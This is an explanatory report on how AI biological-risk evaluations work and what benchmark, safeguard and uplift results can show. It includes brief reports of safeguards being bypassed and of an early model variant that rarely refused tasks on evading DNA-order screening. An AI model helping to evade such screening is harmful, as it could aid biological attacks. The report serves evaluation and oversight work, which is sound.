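# What different assessments of AI biological risk can and cannot show

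## What an assessment of AI biological risk can be asked

Assessments of AI biological risk are tests and studies of whether an AI system could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or a toxin. AI developers run some before releasing a model, and government institutes, universities and independent research groups run others. Most of this work concerns large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which can explain published science, help plan experiments and, with the right software, carry out long tasks as "agents". A smaller part concerns biological AI models, which developers train on data such as protein or DNA sequences to predict or design molecules. The two overlap more than they used to because language-model agents can now operate biological AI models, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy research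 institute GovAI.

The results are used in regulation and in decisions about whether to release a model. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). Developers also condense the results into ratings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", based partly on accuracy scores on three sets of biology questions. Inferring a risk rating from those scores takes a good deal of argument, because the scores measure only how well the model answers the questions.

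### Four questions about one model

Discussions of these results often mix up four questions. What can the model do? What will the deployed system do when someone asks it for harmful help? What do people achieve with it that they would not have achieved otherwise? How much does the risk of harm change?

Different assessments of the same model can give very different answers, as a hypothetical case shows. A model answers 80% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, but the company's public chatbot, which runs on that model, refuses to answer nearly all of them. Researchers give volunteers a version without refusals, and they complete a laboratory task no more often than volunteers who have only a search engine. The attackers the government worries about most cannot get the materials they would need, no matter what information the chatbot provides. All of these findings could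 be true of one model at the same time, and a journalist could honestly describe it as either alarming or harmless.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mainly distinguishes between "is the model capable?" and "is the model useful?". NTI, an American non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, convenes a working group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, that makes a finer distinction. Its participants work for organisations that evaluate models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (August 2026), which sets out the group's programme, separates what evaluators test from the conclusion their findings can support. It describes three kinds of assessment and states that none of them directly measures biological risk.

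A capability evaluation tests how well a model, or a configured system, performs specified tasks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, uses nearly the same definition in its best-practice document on automated testing. A configured system is a model with particular instructions, settings, tools and surrounding software. Evaluators always test a model in some configuration, and changing any part of it can change the score. NTI gives the example of the setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. The same model can score differently on "high" and "max", and reports do not always state which one the evaluators used. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. A capability evaluation also needs construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability that people take it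 to measure. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) complain in *Measurement to Meaning* that developers support grand claims about general reasoning with scores on narrow exam-style questions. A claim about "bioweapons capability" based on a biology quiz raises the same concern.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters or monitoring limit harmful help in a stated configuration. Good results show that the controls worked in that configuration, but not whether the underlying model could give harmful help without them. Test scores can hide this ability, because a model that refuses to answer can get the same mark as one that does not know the answer. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper on agent tests in biology, reports that standard multiple-choice benchmarks do not distinguish between the two. In its tests, some refusals appeared when the model had a tool interface and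 disappeared when the researchers removed the tools. A developer who tests only the model with safeguards may therefore publish low scores that would rise if someone bypassed the safeguards. For this reason, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such evaluations, ask developers to state which safety measures were active during each test.

The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose release the developer cannot undo. The developer's filters and monitoring do not apply to downloaded copies, so a test of the safeguards on the developer's own chatbot covers a product that an attacker does not have to use.

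Uplift is the change in what people achieve when they have the AI, compared with having only their other resources. An uplift study measures it by comparing a group with AI access to a control group without it. RAND's guidance on test design, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), compares AI access with status quo tools such as internet search. What an uplift study can show depends on who took part, what they did and what other resources they had. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in complete beginners who had never used generative AI, but possibly a good deal in the same people after six months of practice. Another distinguished two questions that decision-makers tend to merge: how well people use AI for a task today, and how well they would use this model a few years after its release. A study run before launch answers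 the first, but the second is surely more important for an open-weight model, which stays available indefinitely.

### Sorting tests by method and by domain

The older and more widely used classification comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. It sorts evaluations along two dimensions. The first is method. Benchmark evaluations are standard sets of questions or tasks that evaluators can repeat on many models, mostly with automatic grading. In red-team exercises, people try to get harmful help from a model and change their approach as they go. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have other resources.

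The second dimension is the domain, or kind of ability. Scientific knowledge covers general biological facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning covers research skills such as reviewing literature or reading a graph. Hazardous biological knowledge covers what a person would need to know at a particular stage of creating a biological threat. The forum names six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. The last domain, automated processes, covers whether a system can carry out such steps itself.

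The two dimensions describe a test well but do not determine which question it answers. The forum lists refusal tests among its benchmarks, so a "benchmark result" may concern either ability or safeguards. CSET groups red teaming with studies of real-world usefulness, while NTI's group counts it as one possible design for a capability evaluation. Each usage makes sense. Experts who attack the public chatbot learn about its safeguards, but if they were given a version that never refuses, they would learn about capability instead. A reader who knows only that "experts red-teamed the model" cannot tell which of the two was tested.

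The Frontier Model Forum wrote its taxonomy for language models and expected to need new categories. Its later brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), covers agents that coordinate several biological tools across a whole workflow, from planning to laboratory automation. Testing such agents involves more choices than giving a quiz does. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026), Paskov, Lee and colleagues argue from their own evaluations that decisions about how to define, run and score a test materially affect what its results imply about risk, and that evaluators often don't document those decisions.

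### From a capability to a risk

NTI's group says that inferring a change in risk from a test result requires two things. The first is a threat model that specifies an actor, a setting, a pathway to harm and the steps that limit the actor. The second is evidence that the measured capability removes or eases a bottleneck in that pathway, or makes the resulting harm more severe.

An example with invented numbers shows why the bottleneck matters so much. Suppose an attacker must complete three steps, with chances of success of 80%, 50% and 2%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.8%. An AI that raises the first chance to 95% lifts the total only to 0.95%, while one that raises the third to 20% lifts it to 8%, ten times the starting figure. A model's excellent score on a test of the first step could therefore be almost no evidence about risk.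 Real steps are not independent, and nobody knows the true percentages, but even a very good model can add little at a step where people already usually succeed.

The argument depends on where the bottleneck lies, and specialists disagree about that. It may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is learned by doing and hard to write down, or it may be access to materials and a working laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight AI companies. They found no published information on biological risk tests from four of them and judged that the other four companies' tests hardly addressed either bottleneck. They also thought that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists do not rank it far above other obstacles. On access, they noted the counter-argument that many people can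 already use suitable facilities. Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the more worried position stated in their title, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, and call for benchmarks built on the structure of the whole task. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI so far helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. They cite, among other evidence, a trial of 153 people in which AI access did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks.

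The bottleneck also depends on the actor. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting support but still lack skill, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. Insiders at a laboratory may already be past the checks that stop everyone else. NTI's group also distinguishes AI that lowers barriers for people with little expertise from AI that expands what capable people can do. A test that suits one of these concerns may be useless for the other.

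The choice of tests does not always follow from the threat model. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a scheme from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that links what a model can do to who might misuse it and under what conditions. Its threat scenarios include the development of novel biological agents, but it does not test autonomous biological research or language models' use of biological tools, citing a lack of standardised benchmarks. This is understandable, but it means that the available benchmarks partly determined which risks the assessment could detect.

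Even a complete account of one pathway would not be enough to estimate risk. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. An uplift study with volunteers can provide evidence about how often people succeed, but it cannot show whether easier access to advice would tempt more people to try.

### Absolute and relative uplift

Researchers can express the result of an uplift study in two ways. Let T be the share of people who succeed with the AI and C the share who succeed in the control group. Absolute uplift is the difference, T − C, in percentage points. Relative uplift is the ratio, T ÷ C. Of two results, one can have the larger absolute uplift and the other the larger relative uplift, as these invented figures show.

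| Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 people | Participants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4-fold | 30 | about 420 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5-fold | 200 | about 95 |

Readers told only "fourfold" for the first row won't know that 96 people in 100 still fail, and those told only "3 points" won't know that successes have quadrupled, which matters a great deal if each success could be a catastrophe. Anyone who knows the control group's rate can calculate either measure from the other, so a report needs to state only that rate and one of the two measures. Without the rate, a ratio can be close to meaningless. Ho and Berg found an example in the AI company Anthropic's account of a trial on planning the acquisition of bioweapons. The company set a threshold of fivefold uplift, but the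 group with internet access alone scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, and the published description did not state whether scores could go above 100%. A ratio also can't be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, which is quite possible in a hard task.

The last column of the table gives the approximate group size a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, at the usual 5% significance level. This chance of detection is called statistical power. Few studies are large enough for the first row. The median sample among the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews was 110 people, or 55 in each group if the researchers split them evenly. A study of that size would miss a rise from 40% to 60% more than four times in ten. A rise from 1% to 4% would mean about two successes with AI and one or none without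 it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from such a study would not rule out a fourfold increase.

Both measures also depend on the baseline, which is the performance evaluators compare a result with, such as that of experts or of people with only internet search. The baseline changes as AI tools spread into ordinary software and freely available models improve. Small gains over a changing baseline can add up to a large one, which one interviewed expert called a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model raises people's success rate by 5 percentage points over the best model already available, every release looks like a minor change, but after four releases the success rate is 20 points higher than it was with a search engine.

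Uplift is harder to compare between actors who start with different abilities. A state programme may show less relative uplift than a novice because it was already good at the task. Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement could still matter more for the state programme, which has the specialists and equipment to use it.

### How much a result should change a belief

A test can be strong evidence when it comes out one way and weak evidence when it comes out the other. Imagine that evaluators somehow knew the truth about a large number of models. Of the models that would help an attacker, 95% pass a certain biology test. Of the models that would not help, 70% pass as well, because the test covers much that any well-read system knows. ("Pass" means a score high enough to cause concern.)

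Under Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds that a model would help by the ratio of the two percentages. That ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, for a pass and 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17, for a failure. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the model would help would raise that estimate to about 25% after a pass and lower it to about 4% after a failure. A failure is therefore good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability (rule-out evidence), while a pass is poor evidence that it has one (rule-in evidence). Ho and Berg judge actual biology benchmarks the same way, finding poor performance reassuring and strong performance highly ambiguous. Anthropic's stated reason for adding protections to its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 fits this pattern. The company said that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, but did not claim to have shown it.

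But a failure is less reassuring when the elicitation is poor. Suppose evaluators prompt carelessly, so that half of the helpful models fail along with 60% of the others. The ratio for a failure becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.6, about 0.83, and the suspicion that the model is helpful falls only from 20% to 17%. NTI's group therefore treats low performance as a reason to rule out a capability only when the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators elicited the system adequately.

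Progress also weakens rule-out evidence by saturating tests. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Once every new model passes, evaluators no longer get failures, which are the informative result, and passes hardly change the odds. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks had become uninformative. Some harder tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

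Ruling a capability in requires a test that harmless models rarely pass, which usually means a harder task that is closer to the real one. If 40% of helpful models passed such a test and only 4% of the others did, a pass would multiply the odds that a model is helpful by ten, while a failure would cut them by little more than a third. A realistic uplift study of a single pathway is probably a test of roughly this kind. A clear positive result would be hard to dismiss, but an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on the pathway studied does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. Because the same score can support such different conclusions, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what results would rule a capability in or out, and whether, before running the test, they registered the conditions that would overturn their conclusions.

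## Question sets that test a model's biological knowledge

The most common capability evaluation in developers' reports is a benchmark of questions with known answers. Ho and Berg note that results from these benchmarks are easier to compare over time and between companies than results from any other kind of biological test. The meaning of a score still depends on the content of the questions, how strictly the answers are marked and whose performance serves as the baseline.

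### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge of laboratory virology. It developed the original version's 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Older benchmarks mostly tested academic facts. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that they missed troubleshooting, in which a researcher has to interpret an ambiguous result, often by eye, and decide what to do next. Much of the knowledge this requires is tacit, and colleagues pass it on in conversation.

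A typical question describes a laboratory problem, gives the necessary background, often with an image, and asks which of several factors matter. Topics include virus isolation, tissue culture and genetic manipulation. The question set excludes general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, and its questions are meant to have answers that nobody could simply look up online.

Other experts then review the questions. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe this step in detail for a different benchmark. They hired people who had a biology PhD or were working towards one, and put each question through several rounds of review and revision. Reviewers checked that the answer was correct and that the question contained enough information to reach it. Mistakes that survive review matter more as models improve, because a model that answers correctly loses the mark when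 the answer key is wrong. A further difficulty with VCT is that some of its problems, as Ho and Berg point out, are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus.

SecureBio recommends a "multiple-response" format for marking. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every correct one and none of the others. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i and Ŝᵢ is the set selected, then

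score = (number of questions where Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ) ÷ (total number of questions).

There is no partial credit. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements has about a 3% chance of finding the right combination, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options.

For the human baseline, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. Nobody had to answer all 322 questions, so the average combines many specialists' results on different parts of the test. This makes it fairer to the experts, but individual results can be based on very few answers. On another SecureBio test, World Class Biology, the only expert to beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

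### Scores on the test since 2025

In June 2025, the highest VCT score that Ho and Berg could find was 43.8%, for OpenAI's o3. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full set, the best result SecureBio had recorded by then. It also did better than every expert who had taken the test.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives newer scores for 13 open-weight models on a July 2026 revision of the test. The revision has 279 questions, but the report uses only the 107 that need no images. Experts averaged 21.1% on these. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third with 52%. People can therefore now download models that score more than twice the expert average on the text questions. GLM-5.2's score does not show that it is better at virology than GPT-5.5, because the two models answered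 different sets of questions.

All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between the model and the experts, so a score twice the expert average does not mean twice the knowledge. Suppose every question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p⁶. The experts' 22% corresponds to a p of about 0.78, and a model's 52% to about 0.90. The model would still have a real advantage, because it would misjudge roughly one statement in ten and the experts about two in ten.

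*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a comparison of 27 models on eight benchmarks, measures a model's lead over experts differently, as a share of the gap between the experts' score and a perfect score. o3 scored 43.8% and the experts 22.1%, so o3's lead was 28% of that gap.

### What LAB-Bench, LABBench2 and WMDP measure

Ho and Berg found that the most common public benchmarks in developers' biological evaluations were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench and WMDP test different things from VCT.

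LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, tests whether a model could be a useful research assistant in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding information in papers, reading figures and tables, using databases, working with DNA and protein sequences, and spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg are particularly doubtful about the protocol questions, whose writers took public protocols and inserted errors for the model to find. It is unclear how closely these errors resemble the ones people make in practice. An attacker could also read the correct public version.

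LABBench2 (Laurent and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has about 1,900 tasks that test similar abilities under more realistic conditions. Most questions are no longer multiple choice. A model may have to find the right paper before reading a figure in it, or extract a sequence from a file. Some design tasks have many valid solutions, so a program checks whether a proposed design would work in simulation.

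Of these question sets, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has the subject matter closest to weapons. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes its biology part as 1,273 multiple-choice questions on areas such as reverse genetics, viral vector engineering and past bioweapons cases. But Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble items from a science quiz. They suggest that this may reflect WMDP's purpose, which was to help researchers develop "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A broad sample of related facts is useful for that purpose, but much less useful for estimating what a model would contribute in a laboratory.

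| Question set | Main subject | Usual answer format | Relation to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting in virology | Select all correct statements | Methods with both beneficial and harmful uses |
| LAB-Bench | General research tasks in biology | Multiple choice | Not designed to measure it |
| LABBench2 | Similar tasks in realistic settings | Mostly open answers | Not designed to measure it |
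| WMDP (biology) | Facts related to biological weapons | Multiple choice | Stand-in for hazardous knowledge |

Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it tests tacit knowledge that would matter for work with viruses. This seems right, so a reader learns very little from a phrase like "scored 85% on biology benchmarks" unless the benchmarks are named.

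### Why the same model can get different scores

The answer format alone can change a result. Evaluators can run VCT with a single correct option, with multiple responses, or with open answers marked against a rubric. Models did worst on the multiple-response version, even though open answers might seem harder.

In LABBench2, scores also depended on how models received the material. Laurent and colleagues asked questions about figures and tables in three ways: with the image, with the whole paper, and with nothing, so that the model had to find the paper itself. Performance fell at each step. Web search and running code helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. GPT-5.2 Pro scored artificially low on tasks that used files because its interface did not accept the right file types. The Beam team found a smaller problem of this kind, in which some models copied a stray dollar sign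 from the answer instructions and the marking software treated their clear answers as missing.

Refusals cause larger distortions. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test asks about laboratory work with viruses of particular concern, and a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. Counting refusals as wrong answers would put its score below 10%, which would suggest that it knows little about the subject. On the questions it answered, however, it outperformed GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7%.

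Leaving refusals out creates a different problem, since the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. With refusals excluded, SecureBio scored GPT-5.2 Pro at 63.2% on World Class Biology and GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. But GPT-5.2 Pro had refused about 16% of the questions. Counting those as errors would reduce its score to roughly 53%, and most of its lead would disappear. A report should therefore give the refusal rate and the scores with refusals excluded and counted as errors. The Beam report does this for World Class Biology but not for its three exact-match tests, including VCT, where it counts refusals as wrong answers.

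SecureBio runs all models on its public dashboard with identical configurations to keep comparisons fair. This is sensible for tracking trends, but it can underestimate what a particular model can do, because models may need different prompts or tools to perform well. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try the settings that suit the model being tested, even if this makes its score harder to compare.

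### Saturation and contamination

By mid-2025 models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP, according to Ho and Berg. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called VCT saturated too because models had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg disagreed. The best score was still below 44%, which left plenty of room to distinguish better models from worse ones. Models can beat experts on a hard test years before they saturate it.

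A test can also stop distinguishing the leading models long before they reach 100%. In the Beam comparison, all 13 models beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. The top five were within one percentage point of each other. The test has only 100 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 60% a standard error of about five points, and the order of those five is almost no evidence of which model is better. Repeating the same questions does not remove this uncertainty. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The 0.3% presumably describes how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again, because the choice of 322 questions alone would produce a standard error of nearly three points.

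When models saturate a question set, evaluators usually write harder questions. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench, so the new version can again measure progress. But harder questions are not necessarily more relevant to misuse. World Class Biology tests knowledge that only a handful of leading scientists have, and a novice attacker seems unlikely to need most of it. Tests beyond human expert performance will also need new tools, according to Cai in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. One difficulty is that experts will no longer be able to supply a meaningful baseline or settle disputed answers.

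Another reason to distrust a high score is contamination, where a model has seen the questions or their answers during training, or finds them online while taking the test. Anyone can download WMDP and LABBench2, which makes them easy to use but also means their questions can easily end up in training data. To guard against contamination, Laurent and colleagues asked about obscure database entries that a model is unlikely to have memorised, and based some protocol questions on unpublished material. But they also reused some LAB-Bench questions in reworded form, and those had been public since 2024.

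Contamination matters more for some tests than for others. A model that has memorised a hazardous fact from WMDP does know that fact, but one that has memorised the answer to a troubleshooting question may be unable to help when the experiment goes wrong in a slightly different way. Contamination is also difficult to detect from scores alone. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop in scores from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 to open answers and more realistic tasks. This is plausible, but models that had memorised parts of the old test would show a drop too. Because the questions and the format changed together, the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

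### What low and high scores support

A low score on VCT can be good evidence that a model would be a poor adviser on virology. An adviser on a difficult virology project must at least be able to answer clear, self-contained questions about common problems. A model that fails when an expert has already described the problem and supplied the possible answers will probably do worse with a vague description from a beginner. As with all rule-out evidence, the strength of a low score depends on the test's sensitivity and the quality of the elicitation. Claude Opus 4's refusals show how misleading a low score can be when the elicitation fails.

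This makes question sets reasonable as a first screen. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses LAB-Bench and WMDP as preliminary tests before more detailed ones. The reviewers gave the framework only 10% for quantitative thresholds because it did not state which results would trigger protective measures. Without a cut-off, the developer is left to decide whether a score is low enough after seeing it. Question sets have also lost most of their screening value for leading models, which now do well on nearly all of them, but they can still clear small models or models whose developers removed hazardous material from the training data.

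Answering clear questions may be necessary for giving good advice, but it is not sufficient for helping someone produce a result. Virologists get almost four in five VCT questions wrong by the strict marking and still run experiments successfully. The test therefore captures only part of what makes them competent in a laboratory, and a model's higher score does not show that it has the rest. The laboratory trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier also suggests this.

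These scores are hard to read as evidence about novices because experts wrote the questions, choosing the relevant details and using the correct terms. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong symptom. McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording for developers describes the worry as PhD-level advice that reaches novices "in an accessible manner". VCT tests the quality of the advice, but not whether a beginner could ask for it and follow it. It also tests only a single exchange, as Cai acknowledges. This could make a model look less useful than it is, since a chatbot can ask follow-up questions and correct a misunderstanding. Studies in which novices answer such questions with help from AI test novices' use of these models more directly.

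A high score can still be informative. Ho and Berg think that beating experts on VCT lends some credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs, because the questions are difficult and practical. They also distinguish physical skill, which a text test cannot measure, from other tacit knowledge that people could write down but rarely do. People who thought AI lacked this second kind of knowledge should have changed their minds after seeing the scores, but those who doubted amateurs' physical skill and access to a laboratory have much less reason to.

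### Epoch AI's review of developers' tests

In a review that the research organisation Epoch AI published on 13 June 2025, Ho and Berg examined whether developers' tests gave strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They found that question-based benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

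These percentages are based on very small numbers: four benchmarks among ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, two among four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four among five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only question sets with fixed answers and automatic marking counted as benchmarks, and the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic used counted as one evaluation. Counting those parts separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 in 13, or 54%. Google DeepMind had the same number of benchmarks as Anthropic, but its share is higher because its list of tests was shorter. The figures therefore support the claim that developers relied heavily on question sets, but not a precise ranking of the companies.

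For the rest of the evaluations, developers often gave so little detail that outsiders could not tell what a test measured. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects dangerous information, but they doubt that it explains every omission, such as leaving out the range of possible scores. Third parties could help by checking the details that developers withhold. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the 28 criteria in McCaslin and colleagues' standard, allows developers to withhold sensitive details if a third party has attested to them.

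The review concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it did not conclude that the models were safe. It considered the danger plausible in light of the tests, and Anthropic largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It called for harder evaluations, including experiments with people in laboratories.

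The review describes the models and reports of mid-2025. Question sets are still a large part of the evidence, but at least some developers now publish other kinds of results beside them. Four of the eight evaluations in the Beam report's section on biological weapons are sets of knowledge questions: the three with exact-match marking and World Class Biology, which has free-form answers. The other four test agents, refusals and people working with the model.

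### Building a benchmark from the steps of an attack

If existing question sets are flawed because they sample biology in general, one remedy is to start from what an attacker would have to do. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's own work as moving from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it expands harmful capabilities. The most systematic proposal of this kind, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, December 2025), makes three criticisms of earlier benchmarks.

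The first criticism of these benchmarks is that overall scores can mislead. A model might fail 75% of the questions, and its score would look reassuring, even if the 25% it answers give fairly complete help with one important task. A score can also exaggerate progress. If twenty questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that acquires it will appear to have made a large advance. The second criticism is that benchmarks don't account for differences between attackers, although a state programme and a small extremist cell would ask very different things. The third is that a biological attack also involves practical planning, such as avoiding detection, which biology questions leave out.

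The proposed framework has five levels. It divides broad categories of activity into elements, and elements into tasks. The tasks lead to questions that an attacker might ask, and each question can become one or more prompts for a model. The team started with bacterial threats. Ten specialists helped define 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven specialists and eight non-specialists then wrote 2,991 questions. The team removed those that people could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

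In the next stage, which the paper describes only as a plan, researchers would turn the questions into prompts and try to answer them with ordinary search tools. The benchmark would consist of the prompts that are hard to answer this way. This would address a weakness of WMDP, on which a model can score well by repeating textbook facts that anyone could find.

The framework deals well with the criticism of total scores because every question belongs to a task, so evaluators could report that a model helps with one part of the process and not another. They would still need to decide how much each task matters. The specialists marked tasks as essential or merely preferable and guessed how much AI might help with each, but those judgments are not estimates of where attackers usually fail. Evaluators also can't just average over all the questions. The largest category has 279 questions and the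 smallest has 30, so an average would give the most weight to the topics for which contributors thought of the most questions.

Including non-specialists should make the questions more realistic, but it only partly solves the problem of expert phrasing. These non-specialists were graduate students or people of similar ability, and they worked from a list of tasks that specialists had drawn up. A real novice would not have that list, and knowing which problem to ask about next may be a large part of what a novice lacks. The team also only partly answers the third criticism, because the questions about terrorism in general that it left to other benchmarks include some of the practical planning it had accused earlier benchmarks of neglecting.

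The more basic objection remains that good answers do not show what people would achieve. Ackerman and colleagues use "uplift" for a model's advantage over another information tool, and they would treat a correct, detailed answer that search cannot provide as a sign of it. No person takes part in that comparison, and a model could answer every prompt correctly while its user still failed in the laboratory. Ackerman and colleagues say that benchmarks are insufficient on their own and recommend combining them with methods such as red teaming.

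The team is withholding the full task list because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. This should also keep models from seeing the questions in training, although the prompts the team plans to add from existing benchmarks may include some that models have already seen. However, the secrecy also means that few outsiders can check whether the tasks are the right ones.

The 2025 paper describes the structure but tests no models, so there are no results to show whether the approach works better than VCT. Even with results, comparing the two would be difficult because the paper's approach covers bacteria and VCT covers viruses. A convincing test would give both kinds of questions to several models, then check which set of scores better predicts how much those models help people with a realistic task.

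## Tests of AI agents and specialised biological models

In a test of an AI agent, evaluators give the model a goal, some files and software it can run, then leave it to work, sometimes for hours. The agent might open a folder of code, find the right program, run it, read the error message and try again, whereas a question set ends once the model has answered. Evaluators score what the agent produces, how it got there, or both.

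### What changes when a model can act

The task environment includes the files, programs and databases the agent can use, perhaps internet access, and limited time and computing power. The agent also needs a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. An agent may fail because the model doesn't understand the biology, but it may also fail because a firewall blocked a download or time ran out.

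A small chance of error at each step also adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a person corrects half of the mistakes, the figure rises to 60% (0.95¹⁰). A test in which the agent works alone can therefore understate what the agent and a moderately attentive user could do together.

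Scoring only the final result also hides how close an agent came to succeeding. An agent that gets nine of ten steps right receives the same zero as one that never started. Many evaluators score intermediate steps for this reason, but those scores depend on the evaluators' idea of how to do the task. An agent may lose marks for using a different method that works, or gain marks for running the expected programs even if it doesn't use them sensibly.

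Results also depend on the model's safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early variant without the external filters rarely refused tasks in a test on evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards also refused every request.

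### RAND's test of agents with biological tools

Many biological tools, including biological AI models, come as code with little guidance. A newcomer has to prepare data, choose settings and deal with errors. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could remove this barrier. The threat they modelled was a person with a background in the life sciences but no experience with such tools. They tested four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three open-weight ones (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

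In the first part, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a task and could search the web. Thirty-two questions were about a tool's function alone, and 29 described a design goal with some potential for harm. The researchers asked each question three times with a list of 53 tools and three times without it. On the questions about function alone, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and scores without it were only slightly lower. On the questions with a design goal, many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

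Refusals by the closed models explain part of this drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contain different questions, and the second may be harder, so the drop does not establish that the models know the tools but cannot apply them.

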